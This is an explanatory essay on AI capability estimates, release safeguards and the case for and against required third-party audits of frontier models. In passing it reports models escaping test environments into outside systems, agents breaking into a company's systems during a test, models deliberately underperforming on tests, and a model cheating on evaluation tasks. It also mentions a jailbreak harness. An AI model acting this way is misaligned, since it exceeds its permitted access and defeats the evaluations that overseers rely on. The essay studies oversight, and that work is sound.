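# Capability Estimates and the Safety of Releasing AI Models Without Third-Party Assessment

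## Capability estimates and the decision to release a model

Developers of advanced AI models test each new model before release to judge what it can do, and in particular whether it could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. This judgement is called a capability estimate. Developers use it to decide who gets the model and with which safeguards, which are measures to limit harm. They may train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), monitor how people use the model, or restrict access to vetted customers.

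The developer usually estimates a model's capabilities itself. In a third-party assessment, a separate organisation tests or reviews the model, or the developer's claims and practices. Such assessment is mostly voluntary at present, and people disagree about whether governments should require it before release.

### From tests to release: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Like several of its competitors, Anthropic has a safety framework, a public policy that sets capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

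- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them.
- **CB-2:** the model can stand in for the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team with the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

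Both definitions come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released three weeks before Opus 5.5. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under two names. The public gets Fable, which has stricter safeguards, and vetted organisations can get Mythos. The tests on Mythos 5.1 matter here because Anthropic explained its verdict on Opus 5.5 mainly by comparing the two models.

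Testers cannot safely have people build weapons to find out whether a model helps, so they rely on substitutes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual ones. Automated tests put many questions to the model and grade the answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give it tools and a multi-step task. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, and the difference is the model's "uplift". The institute plans to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to move on to full red teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks, when the early results are worrying.

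A low score on any of these can mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to get it to. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Part of that effort goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. For much of the Mythos 5.1 testing, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

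The results were mixed. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for notable capability on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did badly at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Biologists who red-teamed the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, the grade for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

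One exercise came closer to the question behind CB-2. Teams of PhD-level biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of biologists who specialised in plant disease from the plans of those who did not, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. A cautious assessor might read this as a sign that the model was already replacing some scarce expertise, although the specialists kept a slight edge and none of the comparisons involved a world-leading expert. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. No single score settled this, so the estimate depended on how Anthropic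 weighed conflicting evidence.

Anthropic reached the same verdict for Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic then chose the safeguards. For models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, it runs classifiers in real time, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Opus 5.5 also has the "expanded" biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which restrict research that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Professionals who need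 more can apply for verified access.

The estimate affects these choices even when no threshold is involved. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 two months before Opus 5.5, with looser restrictions because it had found that model less able to exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity and tightened the safeguards to match.

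Developers also set the capability thresholds and can change them. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold from significantly helping people develop any kind of novel weapon to replacing world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that Anthropic had presented a revision as a clarification. The same model could exceed the old threshold but not the new one.

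### Two errors and two harms

A missed hazard is a model that its assessors judge to be below a capability threshold when it is above it. A false alarm is a model that they judge to be above the threshold when it is below it.

Underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities can lead to misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate through making a known weapon, but its developer tested it half-heartedly and concluded that it could not. The developer would see no reason for the CB-1 safeguards and would release the model without them. Harm would still require someone who wanted to cause it and had the materials.

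A false alarm also does harm, because legitimate users lose access to a model that was safe to give them. Anthropic accepted some risk of this on CB-1 when it "conservatively" treated its recent models as passing the threshold, though it found it difficult to say with confidence whether they did. Strict safeguards have already burdened users in biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because the classifiers were stopping harmless work. Those classifier errors were not a false alarm in the sense used here, since Anthropic could have been right about Fable 5's capabilities and still have blocked too many biologists. But a false alarm would put the same kind of burden on users without any benefit.

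The other harm, misapplication, comes from overestimating how useful a model is. Users in good faith give the model work it does less well than they were led to believe. For example, a laboratory manager might read that a model matches specialists, give it a calculation, and act on a wrong answer.

A model can be open to both harms at once, because its abilities do not all improve together. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very reliable for reviewing scientific literature, but they also documented scaling errors of an order of magnitude and figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while those who did not carried them forward. This weakness helped to keep the model below CB-2, since a weapons team would still need an expert to check its work, but it also endangers honest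 users who have no expert to consult. Capability thresholds do not protect these users, because Anthropic designed its policy for catastrophic risks. A customer deciding whether to trust a model with a job has to rely on benchmark scores, the developer's description and personal experience.

### Whether the estimate is right, and whether anyone can tell

The accuracy of a capability estimate is separate from its transparency. An estimate is accurate if the model can do what the developer thinks it can do, and no more. It is transparent if outsiders can check whether it is accurate. A developer may be right but give outsiders no way to confirm it, or may publish enough detail for outsiders to show that it was wrong.

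Readers can check only part of Anthropic's verdict on CB-2. The Mythos 5.1 system card gives the definition of the threshold, the scoring rubrics and many of the scores. Readers cannot reconstruct how Anthropic weighed the crop-defence exercise against the model's lack of new ideas, so they have to trust its judgement on that step. Other system cards may disclose less. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

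Third-party assessment can improve the accuracy of a capability estimate without improving the public's ability to check it, or the reverse. If an assessor finds an error and tells only the developer, the estimate gets better but the public learns nothing. If the assessor redacts confidential material from its report at the developer's request, readers can be left with a sound conclusion but no way to see the reasons for it.

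### Who assesses, and with what access

The developer does most of the testing itself. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, including some that outsiders had designed. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, helped write the virology questions. Using an outsider's test is not in itself third-party assessment, because the developer still runs the test and interprets the result.

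There are few separate evaluation organisations, perhaps dozens worldwide by one estimate that NPR cites. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio also runs its own evaluations. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that METR and the firm Frontier Design had tested the model before release.

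Governments have their own institutes for assessing AI models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Government institutes can draw on knowledge of national security threats that private assessors lack. Even so, the AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

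How much an assessor can learn depends on their access to the model. The simplest form of access is the public product, which anyone can test without the developer's consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which had no company involvement. All three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Tests of a public product come too late to inform the release decision, and safeguards may hide what the model could do without them.

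Early model access lets the assessor test a version before release, while the findings can still affect the decision. The other 12 METR reports came from partnerships with developers, though not all of that work took place before release. Assessors with early access usually have to work to the developer's timetable, and their access to the model may be limited. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the assessor sees only the model's outputs, from white-box access, which also covers the weights, training data and development documents. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives a limited view of the model's internal workings.

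An embedded evaluator is a third-party assessor with continuing access inside a developer, up to that of an employee. The evaluator could watch training and talk to staff to examine how the developer arrived at its capability estimate, as well as examine the finished model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, for example, an embedded evaluator might find out whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem. Some information may still be withheld. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic kept customer data and the model's architecture off limits when it gave METR this kind of access in October 2026.

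### From the Seoul commitments to embedded evaluators

METR's earliest listed evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early Claude, dates from March 2023. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments declared that testing should be a key part of how countries govern AI. Thresholds became prominent at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a significant role in setting them. Leading developers also voluntarily committed there to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds.

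Developers kept most of the discretion over whether to release a model. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its policy and said it would delay a release if tests showed a model coming close to certain dangerous capabilities, until it had fixes in place. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* pointed out at the end of that year that no binding American rule required Anthropic or anyone else to run such tests. Early in 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as its first independent evaluator, as the company announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Later that year the US government refocused the institute, by then named CAISI, on national security.

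The push for embedded evaluators followed several incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Claude models escaped test environments and got into other organisations' real systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 29 September six companies, among them Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire,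 a company that studies the internal workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less access than Altman had promised.

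## The case for requiring third-party assessment before release

METR and the other embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. Some people want governments to make assessment a condition of releasing the most capable models, so that it no longer depends on an invitation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers decide who gets a model, and with which safeguards, largely on the strength of their own capability estimates.
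2. Some of these estimates are wrong, and some of the wrong ones are missed hazards.
3. A developer gains from releasing a model and bears only part of the harm if the release goes badly.
4. Outsiders cannot tell from public documents which estimates are wrong.
5. Competent third parties would catch some of the errors before release.
6. Therefore, releasing models without third-party assessment carries a risk that developers could have avoided.

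The first five claims are empirical. The claim that developers rely on capability estimates seems uncontroversial. Anthropic, for example, based its safeguards for Opus 5.5 on one. The claims about errors in these estimates, and about what third parties would catch, are harder to establish. The argument depends on how often estimates miss hazards and how many of those misses an outsider would find.

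The conclusion follows if developers rely on estimates, some estimates miss hazards, and third parties would catch some of the misses. But it doesn't show that governments should require assessment. A critic could accept that the risk is avoidable and reply that avoiding it costs too much, or that developers will hire assessors without a law. Supporters of a requirement therefore also need to weigh its costs and benefits, which is partly a matter of values, and to give a reason to doubt that developers will do enough voluntarily. The claims about incentives and public documents provide that reason. Developers would pay for any assessment worth its cost if they bore all the harm from a bad release. Customers and insurers could avoid careless developers if outsiders could spot bad estimates on their own.

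### What developers gain and what they risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model now instead of after another round of testing. Releasing now carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore expects to profit from releasing now, even though the expected damage is five times the extra earnings.

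The company also does not collect all of what users gain from an early release. In the example, releasing now would still be better for society if users gained more than $400 million on top of what they paid. So the incentive argument does not show that developers generally release too early. It is strongest for rare and very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however large the damage.

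The same incentives can distort the capability estimate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest in which developers compete on capability and speed while deciding for themselves when a model is too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. The estimate can be distorted even if everyone is honest, because thorough elicitation is slow and expensive, and a test with too little elicitation tends to produce a low score, which allows the release to go ahead.

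Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see the conflict of interest at every stage, from designing a test to running it and interpreting the result. They argue that how much it matters depends partly on the size of the risk and on whether outsiders can verify the results. They also cite research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular capabilities during tests, so a developer determined to get a low score could probably do so.

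Developers can go back on their safety commitments as well as redraw their capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat, in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation. A weaker pause commitment is also no evidence that Anthropic's capability estimates are biased. The index also credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but a developer can retreat from those too.

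Competition makes voluntary assessment harder to sustain. A developer that pays for an audit and waits for the result spends money and time that its unaudited rivals save. Brundage and colleagues worry that selective participation would put responsible developers at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the least careful companies. Customers may not reward careful developers, since a careless company can make the same safety claims at lower cost. A requirement that covered every leading developer would remove that disadvantage, at least within the country that imposed it. The paper's eight recommendations rely more on accreditation, insurance and government purchasing rules than on a ban on unaudited releases, so it supports the premises of this argument more directly than a legal requirement.

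The argument for third-party assessment works only if "competent" third parties are independent as well as skilled. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an assessor that depends on AI companies for repeat business has a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

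### Why publishing more would not be enough

A cheaper remedy would be to require developers to publish more about their tests. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults, 89% supported mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

Brundage and colleagues also want developers to disclose more, but they give several reasons why disclosure alone cannot settle whether to trust a developer. Some information should stay confidential, because developers have trade secrets to protect and a full account of how a model might help with a weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would be useful to attackers. What developers do publish takes expertise to interpret, and it rarely includes the precise test conditions needed to make sense of a score. Even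 in a longer system card, the developer would still choose what to publish and could soften or leave out bad results.

Supporters of required third-party assessment expect the dangers of AI models to become harder to judge from outside. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, so testing the public product would reveal less. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests, and an outsider would struggle to detect this from published scores.

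An auditor could read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, an auditor could have examined how Anthropic weighed the crop-defence exercise against the model's lack of new ideas, then reported whether the reasoning was sound without publishing anything useful to a weapons team. Hospitals and government agencies that cannot test a model properly could also use the auditor's assessment to judge how reliable the model is and avoid misapplying it. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have less to gain from the release than the developer.

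Other industries already require outside checks, although many adopted them only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues cite American drug approval, which became mandatory after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also blame excessive self-certification for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because drug regulators and aircraft inspectors have mature methods, whereas the UK AI Security Institute did not think the science was ready for certifying AI models as safe. Still, the drug and aircraft examples suggest that companies can show outsiders sensitive information and stay in business.

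### A worked example: what a second test adds

A second assessment helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose developers have built 1,000 models, and 200 are dangerous because they exceed a capability threshold. The developers' own test catches 140 of the dangerous models (70%) and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless models (10%) and passes the other 720. Without further checks, developers release 780 models with ordinary safeguards, and 60 of them (7.7%) are dangerous.

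Now suppose a third party tests those 780 models. Its test has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the developers' errors, so a dangerous model that got past the developers is no more likely than any other dangerous model to get past the third party. The third party catches 42 of the 60 dangerous models the developers missed and delays 72 of the 720 harmless ones. The dangerous share of the released models falls to 2.7%.

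If the second test repeats the first one's errors exactly, it catches none of the 60. Real tests would probably fall in between. The third row below shows a test half as likely to flag a model, dangerous or harmless, as the one with independent errors.

| | Dangerous models released | Harmless models released | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test only | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Second test, independent errors | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
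| Second test, half as likely to flag a model | 39 | 684 | 5.4% |
| Second test, same errors | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |

Tests that use the same methods share the errors those methods produce. Suppose a model can exploit software vulnerabilities only when it has a good harness, and the developer used a poor one. A third party that uses the same harness will probably miss the capability too, even if its staff are independent. It is more likely to find the capability if it builds its own harness, or gives the model more computing power or further training on the task.

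Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside assessors bring different methods as well as independence. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. With deeper access, an assessor could examine the model's internal activity for capabilities that do not show up in its answers, or look for hidden triggers that change its behaviour. These methods also have weaknesses, but they are less likely to fail for the same reasons as black-box tests. This argument is based on how the methods work and does not show how often they would detect a problem.

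A developer could get much of the benefit of a third-party assessment from a second internal team with a different harness and different questions, if the two teams' errors were independent. The reasons to bring in outsiders are that the second team would have the same employer and launch date as the first, and that the public could not check its work any more easily. Brundage and colleagues add the risk of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. A good second assessment needs both different people and different methods, because they correct for different problems.

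The second test is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its costs. Let H be the average harm prevented by catching a dangerous model, D the average cost of delaying a harmless one, and T the cost of testing one model, including any routine wait for the result. If the tests' errors are independent, the second test is worth having when 42H is greater than 72D + 780T, so the average catch must prevent harm worth more than about 1.7D + 18.6T.

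Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that the lightest audit they propose would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. Testing alone would then cost $5.6 million to $11.1 million for each dangerous model caught in the example. Most missed hazards might never hurt anybody, so H averages over many models that do no damage and perhaps a few that do a great deal. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $10 billion of damage is worth $10 million, which would roughly cover the testing but leave little to cover the cost of delays.

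The result depends heavily on how many models are dangerous. If only 2 of the 1,000 were above the threshold, the second test would delay about 214 harmless models for each dangerous one it caught, and testing would cost at least $640 million per dangerous model caught. That is a good reason to limit any requirement to the most capable models.

The same incentive problem applies here, because a developer deciding for itself would count the price of the test and the revenue lost to delay, but only the part of H that it would have to pay for. It could sensibly refuse a test that was worth having for everyone else. The example also assumes that developers withhold or add safeguards to every model that a test flags, since detecting a hazard prevents no harm unless the developer acts on it.

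### What an audit would let an auditor conclude

"Third-party assessment" could mean two weeks with an early version of the model or several years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a rigorous outside check of a developer's claims and practices that draws on confidential information. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident the auditor can be and how much the auditor must still take on trust.

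| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some with safety classifiers off; a few internal documents | Testers found no evidence of a particular dangerous capability | The capability needs better elicitation; the company does not do what its documents describe |
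| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
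| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

AAL-1 is closest to the second test in the worked example. The auditor runs private tests and some red teaming but largely accepts the company's statements. This may catch honest mistakes if the auditor's methods differ enough from the developer's. It does much less to address the worry that commercial pressure has shaped the evidence, because much of what the auditor sees comes from the company.

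The incentive argument therefore supports AAL-2. At this level, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff about how they actually make decisions, and looks for signs that the model is hiding its abilities. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues think this would expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The audit would still depend on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $1 million or more, compared with several million dollars a year for either higher level.

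In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already possible and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, but they thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and want the few companies with the most advanced models to move up to AAL-2 soon. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October resembles AAL-2 in some ways, though access alone is not an audit. On these estimates, a law passed in 2026 could realistically require AAL-1 and perhaps AAL-2, but neither level would rule out deliberate fraud.

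Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the risk from the company. The company might add new tools or loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still help with them when it works as an agent over many steps. If the company protects the model's weights badly, a thief could run it without safeguards. They therefore want auditors to examine whole companies and to continue after release. Requiring one assessment before each release would deliver only part of what they propose.

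Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would presumably have more work if audits became standard. This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but it would be good to have someone else check their estimates of cost and readiness.

### What surveys of experts show

Two earlier surveys directly measured whether people who know the field think audits are a good idea, though no opinion survey can establish how many missed hazards third parties would catch.

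In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies building highly general AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that these companies should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. The average rating for this statement was 1.8 on a scale from −2 to 2, among the highest in the survey.

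That result is less striking because respondents agreed with almost every statement. Agreement averaged 85%, which the researchers attribute partly to abstract wording. The statement about audits didn't specify who would do them, what access auditors would have, or what would happen if they found a problem. It also concerned what companies should do, not what governments should require. Respondents were less supportive of notifying a government before deployment, which averaged 0.9. The researchers mainly sought respondents with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they already knew of.

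In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and received 76 complete responses. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective. Almost two-thirds included audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together, and 98% considered audits technically feasible.

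But the researchers told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, well implemented, and overseen by a competent regulator. The survey therefore largely assumed that third parties would be competent, which is one of the main points in dispute. In their comments, experts noted the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for skilled, independent auditors. Uuk and colleagues also caution that respondents who agreed a measure would work were not necessarily endorsing it, since they did not weigh its costs. Only 8% of respondents came from industry, compared with 17% of the people approached, so the survey probably underrepresents those who would be subject to the audits.

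Newer surveys are less direct, and none of the figures here is about third-party audits in particular. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts how severe AI risks are and who should take responsibility for them, but not which remedies would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. On cybersecurity, 93% favoured some regulatory standard and 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reached the capabilities in question. They split over the form, with 26% choosing mandatory federal requirements across all sectors and most of the rest preferring standards for each sector or a mixture. Wording can also shift support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, American voters' support for oversight ranged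 from 59% to 78% depending on the question.

Respondents in the security survey also had little confidence that institutions were ready to deliver the safeguards they wanted. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, Brandt and Segal report that the 350 foreign policy experts agreed that nobody is prepared to govern the capabilities that could be coming. Both findings raise doubts about whether a real regulator would be as competent as the one Uuk and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine.

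Agreement among experts is reasonable evidence that audits are a mainstream proposal and that people who know the technology see no obvious reason why they could not work. It is weak evidence about how well audits do work, because the respondents had few real ones to go on. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same workshops may also share the same mistakes, so agreement among 51 of them is weaker evidence than 51 separate judgements would be. Noemi Dreksler worked on both of the earlier surveys and on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is unremarkable in such a small field but is a reason not to count the three papers as independent sources of support.

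## The case for leaving assessment to developers

People can value outside assessment and still oppose a law that requires it. On this view, a developer should assess its own models and decide when a third party would be useful. The developer knows the model best, and every outsider who gets access is a security risk. A legal requirement might also go out of date, delay useful products and burden small companies the most.

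### Who holds this view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest account of how developers use outside assessors. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, holds that third parties "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Assessors can check the developer's work by rerunning tests or reviewing the reasoning behind a release decision. They can also try different methods, including attacks on the safeguards, or provide expertise in a field such as biosecurity. The developer decides when to involve assessors and how deeply. Confirming a few results may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, while a model near or above one might also justify independent tests.

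This is a sensible way to use scarce assessors, and the Forum notes that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. But the developer's own estimate determines whether a model counts as far from a threshold, so a voluntary system may give the least outside scrutiny to the hazards that developers miss, which need it most. A quick outside check of every leading model would reduce this problem, though it would take some of the assessors' time.

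The Forum was describing its members' practices, not campaigning against a law. OpenAI does not simply oppose regulation either. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said he wants safety frameworks to come from "democratic institutions" with technical expertise and broad input (Fortune, 2026).

The clearer opposition is political. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had placed requirements on AI developers. In June 2026 he signed an order that, according to PPC Land, set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly objected that even a voluntary review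 could become mandatory in practice.

Trump returned to the theme in September, when he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

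1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
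4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also accepted that these steps might sensibly become law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is currently no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The third layer covers whether controls work "as intended", which leaves open whether the auditor should test the developer's capability estimate and whether the audit should finish before the model's release. A supporter of a legal requirement could accept almost all of the accord and ask for a deadline, a minimum level of access and a penalty for companies that drop out.

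### How much better developers know their models

A test score depends on the setup as well as the model, and the developer has had months to learn which setup works. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long task's history. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattack exercises when the setup included compaction, so an assessor who left it out would have underestimated the model. Scores also depend on the computing budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An assessor with less money might have stopped far too early to see that improvement.

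OpenAI's best example of work that outsiders could not easily do is its testing of gpt-oss, described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and train it further, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the company's "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI tested this by doing the retraining itself. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise this required, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiments. It changed the final retraining process in response to their advice and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

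Having outsiders review a developer's methods seems reasonable, but it is weaker than an independent test. The reviewers could comment only on the evidence OpenAI gave them, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in running the tests. Such a review also does less to address the conflict of interest, because the company still produces the score.

Developers can share much of what they know about elicitation. OpenAI now gives assessors specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. The law could require every developer to do the same. Outsiders also bring their own skills. Security Institute testers used Codex to build a harness that applied a single jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI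 had supplied. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut the figure to about 6 hours after its reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks.

An assessor also needs to understand the hazard as well as the model. In a blueprint for federal regulation, OpenAI itself wrote that the US government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer may know how to get a model's best answer without knowing whether that answer would help a weapons team.

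The developers' advantage is therefore a good reason for them to run their own tests and help assessors with theirs, but a much weaker reason for them to be the only testers, except where a test needs computing power that no assessor has.

### Leaks and accidents

Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Nobody can recall a leaked model or add safeguards to every copy. If a third-party assessment led to a leak of the weights of a model above a capability threshold, the assessment could do more damage than the release it was meant to make safer.

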